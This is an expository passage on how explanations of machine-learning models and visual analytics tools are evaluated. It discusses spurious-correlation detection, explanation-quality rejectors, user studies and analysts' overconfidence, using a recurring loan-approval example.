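
A joint decision concerns one case at a time, but an auditor may want to know whether the whole model relies on something it shouldn't. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) built image models with such a fault. They added a visible tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background to the training pictures of one class, so that the model could use this signal as a shortcut. They called a model spurious if adding the signal to other pictures made it assign more than 85% of them to that class, and normal if it assigned fewer than 10% that way for every signal and class.

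In their user study, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a model that recognises dog breeds, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them knew that the model might rely on a spurious signal. Each person saw either no explanation or one produced by SmoothGrad, TCAV or influence functions. SmoothGrad is a heatmap method. TCAV measures how strongly an output depends on a concept the user supplies, such as stripes. Influence functions pick out the training pictures that most affected a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

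| Explanation | Normal model, not warned | Spurious model, not warned | Normal model, warned | Spurious model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

The only group that conclusively rejected the spurious model had both a warning and TCAV explanations. Even without a warning, participants who saw SmoothGrad or TCAV explanations rated the spurious model a point lower than the normal one, while those without explanations rated the two the same. A median of 3 means people were undecided, and whether that protects anyone depends on what the organisation does with an undecided report.

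Heatmaps can also raise false alarms. In separate tests without users, Adebayo and colleagues found that heatmaps often highlighted the added signal even when the model ignored it. TCAV was less prone to this, but someone has to name the concept first, so it mostly helps people confirm a suspicion they already have. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a 2022 paper, is more hopeful. It proposes an automated score for how well explanations reveal a spurious signal that nobody has named, and argues that some methods may be effective. But a person can overlook a difference that an automated score detects.

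The lender's difficulty is choosing which applications to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects a signal to examine inputs that contain it. An auditor who suspects that missing credit histories appear as zeros can pull up applications with a zero and see what the model does. Without that suspicion, the auditor may inspect a hundred complete applications, find sensible explanations for all of them, and recommend the model.

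### Why the measures diverge

A loan officer can like an explanation, use it to predict the model's decisions accurately, and still accept the model's mistakes. One reason is that predicting a decision and judging it require different knowledge. Suppose an applicant's credit history is missing and has been recorded as zero. An officer who knows that the model refuses short credit histories will correctly predict a refusal. To see that the refusal is wrong, the officer has to know that the zero stands for a missing entry, and no explanation of the model contains that fact.

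Effort is another reason. People can't do forward simulation without studying the explanation, but a busy officer can act on the recommendation without doing so. Buçinca and colleagues think this explains their reversal. In the proxy task people had to work through the explanations, and they preferred the examples, which they found less demanding. In the real task they could skip that work, and the list of ingredients may have made the AI look competent without prompting anyone to check it. This is a conjecture, since the study didn't measure how closely people read the explanations.

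Most explanations also give reasons for whatever the model has decided. Suppose the lender's model is right on 84% of applications, and officers accept 80% of its correct recommendations and 40% of its wrong ones. They decide 0.84 × 80% + 0.16 × 60% = 77% of the applications correctly. Then suppose explanations make every recommendation more persuasive, so that officers accept 90% of the correct ones and 50% of the wrong ones. Their accuracy rises to 84%, but they are no better at telling good advice from bad, because the gap between the two acceptance rates is still 40 percentage points. The lender could have had the same 84% by letting the model decide.

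The gap between how often people accept correct recommendations and how often they accept wrong ones is more informative than satisfaction or overall accuracy. In Buçinca and colleagues' real task, where each question had only two answers, people who saw examples accepted 78% of correct recommendations and 37% of wrong ones, a gap of 41 points. When they saw ingredients, they accepted 81% and 52%, a gap of 29 points. People trusted the examples less, but the examples were better at helping them decide when to trust the AI.

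### Turning human judgement into a threshold

If people can recognise a bad explanation, a lender might train a program to imitate their judgement and hold back the explanations that fall short. Stradiotti and colleagues propose such a program, called REX. It gives the explanation of a decision *x* a quality score φ(*x*) and compares the score with a threshold τ:

- if φ(*x*) ≥ τ, the user sees the prediction and its explanation;
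- if φ(*x*) < τ, the model abstains, and a person has to decide.

REX learns the score from explanations already labeled good or bad. For each explanation, it receives the feature attributions and numerical estimates of faithfulness and stability.

Stradiotti and colleagues first tested REX on five datasets with simulated labels. They labelled an explanation good only if it was plausible and was not among the least faithful 10% or the least stable 10%. They judged plausibility by comparing the attributions with lists of features that should or should not matter. REX's *AUROC*, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen good explanation above a randomly chosen bad one, ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across the datasets, compared with 0.5 for random scoring.

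The test with people gave a weaker result. It used explanations of a model that estimates the probability that a football shot leads to a goal. Five people rated their agreement with each of 1,050 explanations from 1 to 5, and those averaging below 3 counted as bad. REX reached a modest AUROC of 0.64, even though Stradiotti and colleagues had removed the explanations on which raters disagreed most. The model's own confidence scored 0.46, so a lender that sends only its uncertain decisions to an officer shouldn't expect to catch the explanations people object to.

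These ratings measure plausibility, since the raters could judge whether the reasons made sense for football but not whether the model had used them. The simulated labels do include faithfulness, but only relative to other explanations, so 90% of a method's explanations pass even if the method is unfaithful on nearly every application.

Combining the two standards in one label can even cause REX to withhold an explanation because it is faithful. For three of the datasets, Stradiotti and colleagues used fairness or possible spurious correlation to choose which features ought not to matter. Suppose the lender's model relies heavily on an applicant's postcode, and the explanation accurately gives it a long bar. The explanation is labelled "bad", REX withholds the output, and an officer decides instead. That is probably better for this applicant. But the long bar was also the best evidence that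 the model is unfair, and the lender loses it unless someone reads the withheld explanations. Stradiotti and colleagues suggest a related use for the rejector in later work, to correct models that have learned from misleading patterns.

Stradiotti and colleagues suggest setting the threshold τ so that the share of rejected cases matches either the share people have time to review or the share of bad explanations in the training data. Neither method establishes the point at which an explanation becomes good enough. A lender whose officers can review 5% of applications would hold back the 5% with the lowest-scoring explanations, whether those explanations were terrible or only a little worse than the rest. To justify a particular τ, the lender would need to show that officers make worse decisions with explanations that score below it. The experiments with REX measure how well it predicts the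 labels, not whether explanations improve decisions, and people's preferences in the meal experiment were a poor guide to which explanations helped them.

A tool could show a quality score beside each explanation, instead of withholding the weak ones, and let the user judge. A plausibility score would add little, because officers can already see whether a reason sounds right. A faithfulness score would give them information they can't see for themselves, but an officer who takes a high score to mean the decision is correct may be more likely to let a mistaken refusal stand. The lender could test for this using past applications where it knows which of the model's recommendations were wrong. It would show the scores to only some officers, then check whether the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong recommendations differs between the two groups.

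## Why do these tests transfer poorly to interactive visual analysis?

Most of the tests described so far begin with a finished explanation. A program removes features and compares scores, or a participant reads a bar chart and predicts what the model will do. The lender's analyst never had a finished explanation. They selected applicants, locked features, reran a search, and wrote a note combining what several panels had shown. People use visual analytics to work this way, and doing so violates five assumptions behind the usual tests.

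### What the usual tests take for granted

A faithfulness score applies to one fixed explanation, but on the lender's screen the explanation changes with the settings. Locking income and turnover, for example, replaced one counterfactual with another. Even a setting that looks like formatting can change the content. Suppose a tool averages the attributions for income within ranges that the analyst chooses. Incomes below $35,000 lower the model's score by 0.10 on average, and incomes above that raise it by 0.10. If the two ranges contain the same number of applicants and the analyst merges them, the average becomes zero and income seems not to matter. The analyst can learn little about one of these charts from the other's faithfulness score.

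The difficulty is smaller when users can only browse precomputed results. *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 67 papers on visual tools for explaining neural networks. In 37, users could only browse, so researchers could have scored every explanation beforehand. Users could change the model's input in another 20 and its internals in the remaining 10, which makes the number of possible explanations practically unlimited.

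The usual measures also test one claim per explanation, but the analyst based the note on the counterfactual, the bar chart and the trees. Scoring those panels one by one would have missed the mistake in the note, because each panel was accurate on its own.

A forward-simulation task takes a minute or so, and the model's output is the correct answer. "Find out why the model refused this application" is a much vaguer task. Zhang (2026), in *Complex Cognition*, a theoretical paper on visual analytics, points out that people who compare several models may start without knowing which features to compare, or how many models. Using the psychologist Allen Newell's division of human action by duration, Zhang argues that research on interfaces mostly studies actions that take between a tenth of a second and ten seconds, such as finding an icon, whereas reasoning and problem-solving take minutes or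 hours. Being good at the short actions doesn't guarantee a good analysis. Zhang notes that many teams in visual analytics contests used the same kinds of polished commercial software, yet the quality of their analyses varied greatly.

Experiments with people usually average results over many participants, treating them as interchangeable. This is reasonable when the task is to judge the fat in a meal. But an analyst who knows that the lender's database stores missing credit histories as zeros will learn more from a histogram than one who doesn't, regardless of the tool's quality. Study participants may also not be the people who will use the tool. *Explanation User Interfaces* (2025), a systematic review, finds that AI experts are almost absent from studies that assess transparency, though they appear more often in studies of task performance and usability.

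Finally, an experiment usually shows everyone in a group the same material in much the same order, while analysts choose what to look at and when, which can affect the result. One analyst might open the bar chart first and then spend the session confirming that credit history matters. Another might start with the data, notice that income and turnover rise together, and change them as a pair. They could write opposite notes after using the same tool. In the apartment experiments, people who had estimated the prices before seeing the model were better at correcting its mistakes, which hints at this effect. Researchers could make everyone follow the same steps, but Zhang warns that some people would have to work in an unfamiliar way and might not finish.

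### The cost of a full experiment

Suppose the lender's interface has six views and the lender wants to know which of them help. Each view can be on or off, so there are 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 versions. Testing each version with ten different experts would take 640 experts. The lender can't easily reuse them, because an expert who has worked out why the model refused an application will still know the answer when trying the next version.

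A standard way to use fewer experts is to test only eight well-chosen versions, which would take 80 experts. Eight versions are enough to estimate the effects of all six views only if each view helps by the same amount whatever else is on the screen. But designers link views because they expect them to be more useful together. For example, the data panel helped the lender's analyst mainly by showing that hardly any real applicants resembled the counterfactual, which nobody could have noticed with only one of the two panels.

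### How researchers evaluate these systems

Few research groups could recruit even 80 experts, and most studies are far smaller. Of the 67 papers in La Rosa and colleagues' survey, 24 offered only a usage scenario, in which the researchers work through an example with their own tool, and five included a quantitative user study. The quantitative category can include studies whose numbers come from a questionnaire, which may not show that anyone understood the model better.

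The survey distinguishes exploration, where an analyst looks for patterns, from verification, where the analyst tests a hypothesis about them. Only six systems supported both. This count seems strict, because La Rosa and colleagues also say that the 20 systems with editable inputs let users test hypotheses. Still, analysts using a tool that only helps them find patterns must check elsewhere whether the patterns mean what they appear to mean. Outside researchers can't easily check the tools either, since only 23 of the papers came with public source code.

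A newer count covering the whole field of visual analytics had similar results. Zhang examined 230 papers on visual analytics systems from three major conferences and found case studies in about 48%, user interviews in about 32%, and experiments in less than 7%. The count stops at 2021, but Zhang's preliminary results for later papers are much the same.

*RAGExplorer* (2026), a recent example, presents a tool for comparing systems in which a language model looks up documents before it answers. Four experts evaluated the tool, two of whom had already advised on its design. After a demonstration, the researchers guided each expert for 30 minutes through two case studies they had prepared, although the experts could also explore freely. A questionnaire and an interview followed. Such a session can show that experts understand the tool and can follow an analysis. It is much weaker evidence that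 they would have found the same things alone, or noticed if the prepared analysis had been wrong.

The explanations inside a tool may be untested too. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks by Leveraging Intrinsic Methods* (2024) reports that when developers introduce a new explanation method in a visual analytics system, they tend to skip the evaluations that can be done without users. An analyst may then struggle to tell whether a strange pattern comes from the model, the explanation method or the display.

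Researchers in the field know these criticisms well. *In Defence of Visual Analytics Systems* (Wu, Deng and colleagues, 2022) lists 36 criticisms, condensed from interviews with 24 researchers about what reviewers had criticised in their work, and includes replies from 17 researchers.

### What a successful example supports

A case study can be good evidence for a modest claim. Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, compared the claims in 52 papers on visualisation for machine learning with the papers' evidence. Every paper used a case study or something like it, and 8 measured how well users performed. Most presented one to three examples of the tool being useful. Subramonyam and Hullman call this an existence proof, because it shows that the tool can help somebody. To show that it helps on average, researchers would need many more cases and a comparison with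 what experts do without it.

The examples may also be unusually favourable. In several papers, the same few experts advised on the design and then judged the result. If two loan officers who worry about postcodes help to design the lender's tool, it will probably show postcodes well, and they will probably like it. Their approval doesn't show how well the tool would help someone looking for a different fault. Many of the papers also used well-known datasets that researchers had already studied, so a tool could succeed by showing patterns they expected to see. The papers seldom reported how long the developers had searched for a good example.

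Subramonyam and Hullman also looked at what people did with the insights they gained from a tool. In 27 papers, someone changed a model or its data after using the tool, and in 15 of these an expert did so. Only 19 papers described or measured the effect of a change. Subramonyam and Hullman selected papers whose authors wanted to improve some part of the machine-learning process, so these proportions may not hold for tools meant only to help people understand a model.

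Even a measured improvement doesn't show that the interpretation behind it was true. Suppose an analyst decides that the lender's model is too harsh on short credit histories. The lender removes everyone with less than a year of history from the training data, refits the trees, and gets a more accurate model. But this removal also took out all the missing histories recorded as zeros, and that alone may have produced the improvement.

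### Case studies, field studies and insight counts

Visualisation researchers have developed evaluation methods for open-ended work. In a case study, they follow one or a few people through a realistic analysis and record which views they use and where they get stuck. In a long-term field study, they do this over weeks or months with people's own data and questions, which gives participants time to learn the tool and the novelty time to wear off. In an insight-based evaluation, participants explore freely while saying what they notice, and the researchers count the separate insights, sometimes rating each for depth or importance.

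These methods suit analysts whose goals are vague and whose approaches and expertise differ. But they don't require a correct answer, so they can't show by themselves that an insight is true of the model. Suppose analysts who use a new tool report ten insights per session, of which four are true, while analysts with a spreadsheet report six, of which five are true. The new tool's count is higher, but its users leave with six false beliefs instead of one. The note about credit history would also count as an insight, and might be rated highly for depth because it combined evidence from three panels.

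A tool can even raise the count by displaying patterns that aren't there. Subramonyam and Hullman found that 16 of the 52 papers they reviewed used t-SNE, a method that arranges data with many features on a flat map. With poor settings, t-SNE can show clusters that don't exist in the data, and an analyst can report each one. Analysts who look at many views will also see some patterns that arose by chance.

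Asking experts to rate the insights doesn't solve this, because people can't tell by looking whether a claim about the model is true. In a couple of the papers, researchers tested the insights, for example by checking whether a user's insight still held for other inputs and model architectures. In most, researchers apparently accepted an insight because an expert had observed it.

### An experiment with an interactive tool

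In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) compared an interactive tool of the same name with a plainer one that contained the same information. The interactive tool is for examining the explanations that vision-language models write when they answer multiple-choice questions about images. Hossain et al. first interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners, three of whom hadn't evaluated explanations directly. The interviewees described automatic scores as a common way to evaluate large collections of explanations, but found it hard to know what the scores meant or whether to believe them.

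ExCritique shows three such scores, each between 0 and 1:

- *visual fidelity* is the share of the explanation's claims about the image that another model confirms;
- *contrastiveness* is the explanation's support for the chosen answer, divided by its total support for all the answers;
- *concept attribution* is the share of the relevant things in the image that the explanation mentions.

In one example, a model labeled the relationship between a cow and a sheep as symbiosis, when the correct answer was competition. The explanation's support was 0.915 for symbiosis and 0.995 for competition, so its contrastiveness was 0.915 / (0.915 + 0.995) = 0.48. Concept attribution was a perfect 1 because the explanation mentioned both animals, though mentioning them doesn't help determine how they are related. In ExCritique, a user can find such cases by dragging across the histograms to select high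 values of one score and low values of another, then open an example to see the evidence behind each score.

Sixteen people took part in the comparison, twelve of them PhD students. Each used ExCritique with one dataset and a spreadsheet-style interface with another, and the researchers varied the order. The spreadsheet also showed the score distributions and evidence, and users could sort it, but it had no interactive filters or linked views. Participants had ten minutes with each interface to find as many problems as they could with the explanations or scores.

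| Result | Type | ExCritique | Spreadsheet | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examples opened, average | behavioural | 6.25 | 5.56 | no |
| Possible problems raised, average | behavioural | 2.44 | 1.69 | yes |
| "I understand the quality of the explanations", median from 1 to 7 | self-reported | 6.5 | 5.5 | yes |
| "I understand how well the scores perform", median from 1 to 7 | self-reported | 6.0 | 5.5 | yes |
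| Usability, average from 0 to 100 | self-reported | 69.7 | 72.5 | no test reported |
| Workload, average from 0 to 100 | self-reported | 27.0 | 27.8 | no test reported |

The statements in the table paraphrase the questionnaire. Participants' ratings of efficiency, score transparency, and trust in the scores did not differ significantly between the interfaces. Hossain and colleagues call the tests on the ratings exploratory because they didn't adjust for the number of questions.

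The main behavioural result is that participants raised more problems with ExCritique than with the spreadsheet. The average difference was 0.75 per person, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 1.47, so the true advantage could be very small. Hossain and colleagues also report that nobody independently verified the problems. Participants raised a concern about roughly 39% of the examples they opened in ExCritique and 30% in the spreadsheet. Perhaps ExCritique's filters led them to worse explanations. But some of its ready-made filters have names such as "Weak across all scores", which suggest a problem before users have read anything. Because the problems weren't checked, the study can't show whether participants got better at finding real problems or just became more suspicious.

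Hossain and colleagues expect the advantage to grow as people get used to the tool. Several participants expected this too, but a ten-minute session is too short to test it.

Even a verified count would not have measured faithfulness, because participants compared each explanation with the image and the question, and an explanation can describe an image perfectly without giving the model's reason for its answer. The study is still stronger evidence than a guided demonstration, because participants did the same kind of task with and without the interactive views, and the researchers recorded their actions as well as their opinions.

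### Two proposals from 2026

Zhang proposes treating visual analysis as problem-solving, in which a person uses *operators* to move from an initial state through intermediate states to a goal. For the lender's analyst, the initial state is a refusal and some data, the goal is an explanation of the model's refusal, and the operators are the views and algorithms. The problem is *ill-structured* because the goal is unclear until the analyst decides what to compare this applicant with. Zhang thinks designers pay too little attention to this difficulty. In the 230 papers, about 56% of 1,048 design requirements concerned simple actions such as filtering data.

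Researchers would then evaluate a tool by how well it helps people define a problem, compare ways of solving it and recognise a correct solution. One measure Zhang recommends is *resolution*, the degree to which people can distinguish their correct solutions from their incorrect ones. Analysts who are on average 80% confident in their true notes and 75% confident in their false ones can hardly tell the two apart. Another tool that leaves them 80% confident in the true notes and 40% in the false ones is considerably safer, even if they write just as many false notes with it.

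This measure fits visual analytics well because it lets each analyst take a different route. But researchers can calculate it only if they know which notes are true, and the theory doesn't include a way to determine this. Zhang convincingly explains why the usual tests fit badly, but the paper doesn't test whether evaluations built on the theory would identify better tools.

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, propose showing several explanations of the same model together and looking for disagreement. One of their two case studies is close to the lender's situation. They fitted 200 decision trees to the German Credit dataset, which describes 1,000 credit applicants, each labelled a good or bad risk. Their interface shows separate heatmaps for LIME and two versions of SHAP. Each row is a feature, each column is a range of its values, and the colour shows whether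 those values count towards a bad risk. Squares on top of the colours show how many rules extracted from the trees involve each range.

All three methods associated long and large loans with bad risk, and the rules generally did too. For the feature that records an applicant's other instalment plans, the three methods gave matching results but the rules showed the opposite association. An analyst who saw only one method's bar chart wouldn't have known that this feature needed a closer look.

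Disagreement seems more informative here than agreement. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues say that agreement doesn't show that a model is correct or fair, though they take it as evidence that a pattern isn't specific to one explanation method. But the three methods are not very independent. Two estimate Shapley values, and all three remove or alter features, so they can share a mistake. The interface also gives each feature its own row, so neither the row for the lender's income feature nor the one for turnover would show what happens when both change. Disagreement can also mislead, because a rule adds to a square's size even if very few applicants reach it.

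The evidence that the tool helps people is slight. Three specialists each used it in a single interview, with no other tool for comparison, and the researchers judged agreement between explanations by eye instead of measuring it. All three specialists said they could identify the features driving the predictions and that the tool would help them avoid trusting a model too much. But only one agreed with "I understand why the model made this prediction", and the other two were unsure. Kathirgamanathan and colleagues call the study preliminary and recommend long-term case studies next. They leave for future work the final stage of their method, in which experts use disagreements between explanations to improve the data or the model.

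### Planted faults, logs and tests of components

Planting a fault in a model would give an open-ended study a known answer. The lender could train one model to refuse people from certain postcodes and another without this fault, then ask analysts to examine both. Half the analysts would use the full interface and half a plain table. The lender would count how many found the fault and how many wrongly reported one in the sound model. The analysts could take any route and combine as many views as they liked, because the lender would score only their final claims.

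This requires two groups instead of 64 versions. Suppose 40% of analysts find the fault with the table and 70% with the interface. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, the lender needs about 42 analysts in each group. It could use fewer if each analyst examined several models with different faults. The result would show whether the interface as a whole helps, but not which of its views are responsible.

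In AuditBench, the automated investigator's success depended heavily on how the model had acquired its hidden behaviour, so finding a single planted postcode rule would be little evidence that analysts could find other faults. Analysts who know that someone has planted a fault may also search harder than they would at work. The lender could reduce this problem by telling them that most of the models are sound. Finding a serious fault is also different from explaining an ordinary refusal. To test whether analysts can explain refusals, the lender would need a model whose reasons for individual decisions it already knew.

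Logging the session makes it possible to evaluate an explanation that keeps changing. If the tool records every selection, lock and setting, researchers can restore the chart that was on the screen when the analyst wrote a note and measure its faithfulness. They can also see which tests the analyst ran. For the credit-history note, the log would show that the tool had removed each feature separately but had never removed income and turnover together.

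Zhang cautions that logs record what people do, not how they choose a strategy. They also don't show how an analyst understood a chart. The analyst could therefore write down each claim as they make it, and the tool could store the claim with the state of the screen. Someone would later test the claims by running the model on suitable inputs. The lender could then count true insights using its real model instead of a specially built one. This method works only for claims precise enough to test, and "history seems important" is too vague.

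Testing components separately takes the least effort of these repairs. Zhang suggests running experiments on a system's core tools when testing the whole system is impractical, and describes a sports-video labelling system whose developers tested two central tasks this way. La Rosa and colleagues argue that researchers have to evaluate visual analytics systems as a whole, because a person who works with an AI can make bad decisions if its explanations are wrong. The credit-history note supports their argument, since every panel behind it would have passed its own test. But if loan officers misread the bars, or the counterfactual search returns changes that don't reverse the refusal, the lender should know this before it takes up any experts' time with the full interface. It can run those smaller tests with ordinary staff and save its few expert analysts for the planted faults.

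## How do analysts decide that they have seen enough?

For *Goals, Process, and Challenges of Exploratory Data Analysis* (2019), Wongsuphasawat, Liu and Heer asked 18 professional data analysts from universities and companies how they decide that an exploration is complete. All 18 said they often stopped once they were satisfied that they had met their goal. Nine named time limits as a major factor, and five said they didn't always have a definite answer. The analysts generally worked in rounds and used feedback from colleagues and clients to judge whether to continue.

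When analysts felt they had seen enough depended on the task. Those checking the quality of a dataset usually stopped when they had verified their assumptions and felt they had a good sense of the data. One stopped when he saw no more glaring problems, though he added that this didn't mean the data was clean. Analysts looking for new insights felt less sure. An astronomer said she never knew whether she had explored an unfamiliar dataset fully, and stopped when she had enough material for a paper.

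Some of these reasons are better evidence than others that the analyst is right. A deadline is no evidence at all. A colleague's lack of objections is some evidence, provided the colleague could have spotted a mistake. The lender's loan officers probably couldn't, since they would find "the credit history is short" plausible. One interviewee described a stronger check, in which she and a colleague analysed the same data independently and compared results. But two analysts who rely on the same bar chart can still make the same mistake.

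Wongsuphasawat and colleagues recruited participants through their own networks and wanted to describe the range of practice, so their counts don't reliably show how common each reason is. Their study also covered data exploration and explicitly excluded model diagnostics.

### Stopping while examining a model

There is little direct evidence on when people stop examining a model, and even less on when they stop examining a single decision. In the closest study, *From Curiosity to Caution*, Naqvi, Balaji and colleagues (2026) watched 12 expert and 11 novice data scientists explore a dataset of Titanic passengers and a model trained on it. The participants thought aloud as they worked, had a set of SHAP plots, and could write their own code.

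After some initial exploration, many of the experts felt they understood "enough" and stopped consulting certain plots. They tended to examine one representative plot, skim similar ones, and then rely on intuition shaped by their early impressions. Novices returned to the same plots several times and noticed edge cases that the experts missed.

Participants then answered ten questions about the data and the model. Novices got 80.9% right and experts 74.2%, with almost the same confidence (5.95 and 6.1 out of 7). With so few people, the difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but nothing in the results suggests that the experts' sense of having seen enough was better founded than the novices' confidence. Both groups spent about a third of the session on the SHAP plots.

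*Interpretability Gone Bad* (Kaur, Conrad and colleagues, 2024) compared the work of 119 machine-learning practitioners with and without interpretability tools. Those with the tools spent a fifth as long on the task as those without them, and were 17% less accurate about the data and the model. The researchers explain this by bounded rationality, the theory that people with limited time and attention settle for an answer that seems good enough. If so, the tools made an answer seem good enough sooner. But practitioners may also have misread the tools, in which case more time might not have helped. Researchers could test the two explanations by requiring some participants with the tools to examine the model for as long as those without them.

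### The feeling of having understood

Analysts who stop when they are satisfied may not yet understand the model. The psychologists Rozenblit and Keil found that laypeople think they understand things such as tides and rainbows better than they do. People consistently lowered their estimates of their own understanding when asked to explain these things or apply their knowledge. Rozenblit and Keil called this the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It is stronger for causal explanations than for facts, partly because people find it hard to imagine what a complete explanation would contain. An analyst who has never considered how income and turnover work together may not notice the gap, as they would if they couldn't name a country's capital.

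*I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) tested for this illusion in a setting much like the lender's. Participants played private lenders on a fictional loan platform. They saw 16 loan requests at a time, each with a risk of default predicted by a model of 100 decision trees, and colours showed the Shapley value of each feature. They could also load new requests or make up an applicant. Forty people did this with a moderator present, and 107 crowdworkers did it alone. At several points, everyone rated their understanding of the model from 1 to 7.

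| When participants rated their understanding | With a moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| After seeing predictions without explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After answering eight prediction questions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

By the end, 63% of the moderated group and 72% of the other group rated their understanding lower than they had after exploring the explanations. Writing an account of the model lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group, who also spent longer writing. Ratings fell significantly in both groups when participants saw their scores on the eight questions. The moderated group averaged 2.85 correct answers and the other group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from guessing.

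Part of this fall in ratings is just a sensible response to a poor result, so the ratings before the test are better evidence of an illusion. The crowdworkers rated their understanding between 4 and 5, having been told by Chromik and colleagues that a 4 meant understanding the relative importance of the features. Yet they could predict the model's decisions only slightly better than chance. Their task was also harder than it may have seemed, because they had to work out the model's general behaviour from explanations of single decisions. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) warns that users may form unsupported beliefs about the whole model from such explanations.

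The crowdworkers also stopped early, spending an average of 3.8 minutes exploring the explanations when they could have spent ten. The moderated group spent 9.8 minutes and answered only about 0.2 more questions correctly, although their wrong answers were closer to the right ones. The groups differed in other ways, so the comparison is weak, but it gives little reason to think that more of the same exploration would have helped the crowdworkers much.

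People can also come to understand a model better without feeling that they do. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, cites a finding that showing people a model's inner workings improved their understanding, as measured by tests, but had no significant effect on how well they thought they understood it.

Ease of reading is another unreliable signal. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023) compared four kinds of explanation, including feature importance and counterfactuals. People found an explanation easier to understand when they had a good grasp of what it stated but a poor grasp of what it left unspecified. The lender's bar chart may have this problem. It clearly shows that credit history has the longest bar, but not what happens when income and turnover change together. An analyst who finds the chart clear may stop without noticing this gap.

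### Accepting an account that makes sense

Professionals can be overconfident too. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted whether people earned more than $50,000 a year. Each participant used either SHAP or a tool that displayed a model that adds up a separate curve for each feature. The researchers built six common problems into the task and asked a question aimed at each one. They gave credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion, or any wish for more testing.

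Even so, participants identified only 2.5 of the six problems on average. Their average confidence that they understood the charts was 5.6 out of 7.

Two of the problems resemble the lender's. The researchers had changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, the average age in the data, as if someone had filled in missing values. This made the predictions jump at 38, and four of the 11 participants questioned it. The data also recorded education in two features, so the importance was split between them. Three participants noticed this. Income and turnover can make each other look less important in the same way.

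One participant saw the jump at age 38, couldn't explain it, and decided that it "makes sense" because the chart showed it so clearly. Another compared average ages in the data, found that they agreed with SHAP, and reported the highest possible confidence. That comparison was a weak test because the data contained the same altered ages that the model was trained on.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with experience of machine learning. About half saw explanations with the feature names rearranged, so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident in the model than those who saw the real explanations, but they rated the explanations about as reasonable and the model about as ready to deploy. One of them combined a person's education, marriage, job and race into a story about high income that made "actual sense". About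 two thirds of all participants rated the model highly for deployment.

Experience helped somewhat, since people who had used machine learning for longer gave lower deployment ratings. People who felt surer that they understood the charts tended to read them more accurately, with a correlation of 0.49. But that result compares people with one another, so it doesn't establish how confident an analyst should be before stopping.

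An account that fits an analyst's expectations is often correct, but the analyst might have accepted a different account just as readily. If the lender's bar chart had put income first, the analyst could have written "mainly because of low income" and found that just as sensible. A chart is weak evidence for an interpretation if the analyst would have found a sensible story in almost any chart.

### Why looking for longer can also mislead

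Each extra view gives the analyst another chance to see a pattern that isn't there. Suppose the lender has 20 branches with similar applicants, and the model doesn't know which branch an application came from. The refusal rates will still differ a little by chance. If each branch has a 5% chance of looking suspicious, and the branches are independent, the chance that at least one does is

1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup> = 0.64.

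An analyst's chance of a false alarm rises from 5% when checking one branch to 64% when checking all 20. Statisticians call this the *multiple comparisons problem*. A standard correction divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. If the analyst flags a branch only when a difference that large would arise by chance at most 0.25% of the time, the overall risk falls back to about 5%.

The correction requires knowing how many comparisons the analyst made, which is difficult with an interactive display. A histogram with ten bars contains 45 pairs of bars, and the analyst may glance at most of them without remembering any. Twelve of the 18 analysts in Wongsuphasawat and colleagues' study worked with datasets of several dozen to hundreds of variables. When there were too many combinations to examine, analysts often tried to choose 10 to 20 variables, but 20 variables still form 190 pairs.

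Some of the interviewees ended a round of open-ended exploration when they had a result worth sharing. Stopping this way can leave an analyst with a false finding. Suppose an analyst makes 100 comparisons, and only five contain a real pattern. The analyst spots 80% of the real patterns, and 5% of the other comparisons look convincing by chance. That produces four true findings and about five false ones, so even a careful analyst who stops at the first finding is slightly more likely to stop at a false one than a true one.

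The lender can check such a finding on new data. A branch that looked suspicious by chance has only a 5% probability of looking suspicious again in next month's applications. Claims about how the score responds to a change are easier to check, because a fitted model always gives the same score for the same input. The analyst can raise the applicant's income and turnover together and see how the score changes, and the number of charts already examined doesn't affect the result. Extra views based on the same data and explanation method are much less useful, as the comparison of average ages showed.

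### Claims too vague to be wrong

An analyst can run these checks only after saying what would count as a failure. "Credit history matters" is consistent with almost anything on the lender's screen, so the analyst may feel satisfied with it very early and is unlikely to find a reason to reconsider in any further view.

*Enhancing XAI Interpretation through a Reverse Mapping from Insights to Visualizations* (Nuthalapati, Hinds and colleagues, 2025) lists three obstacles to interpreting explanations: misreading a chart, using a chart that doesn't suit the question, and drawing "ambiguous, untestable insights". The paper's prototype uses a language model to turn an observation typed by the user into a more precise claim. The claim can report a value, relate a feature's values to its attributions, or compare the attributions of different features. The tool prompts the user for missing details,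 highlights the relevant parts of the original chart, and adds a second chart if another kind would show the answer better.

In one example, a user looks at a scatter plot of a model that predicts diabetes progression. The user writes that blood pressure contributes to increased progression in most patients. The tool restates this as a claim that more patients have a positive attribution for blood pressure than a negative one. It then draws a chart that makes the two groups easier to compare, and the chart shows the claim is false.

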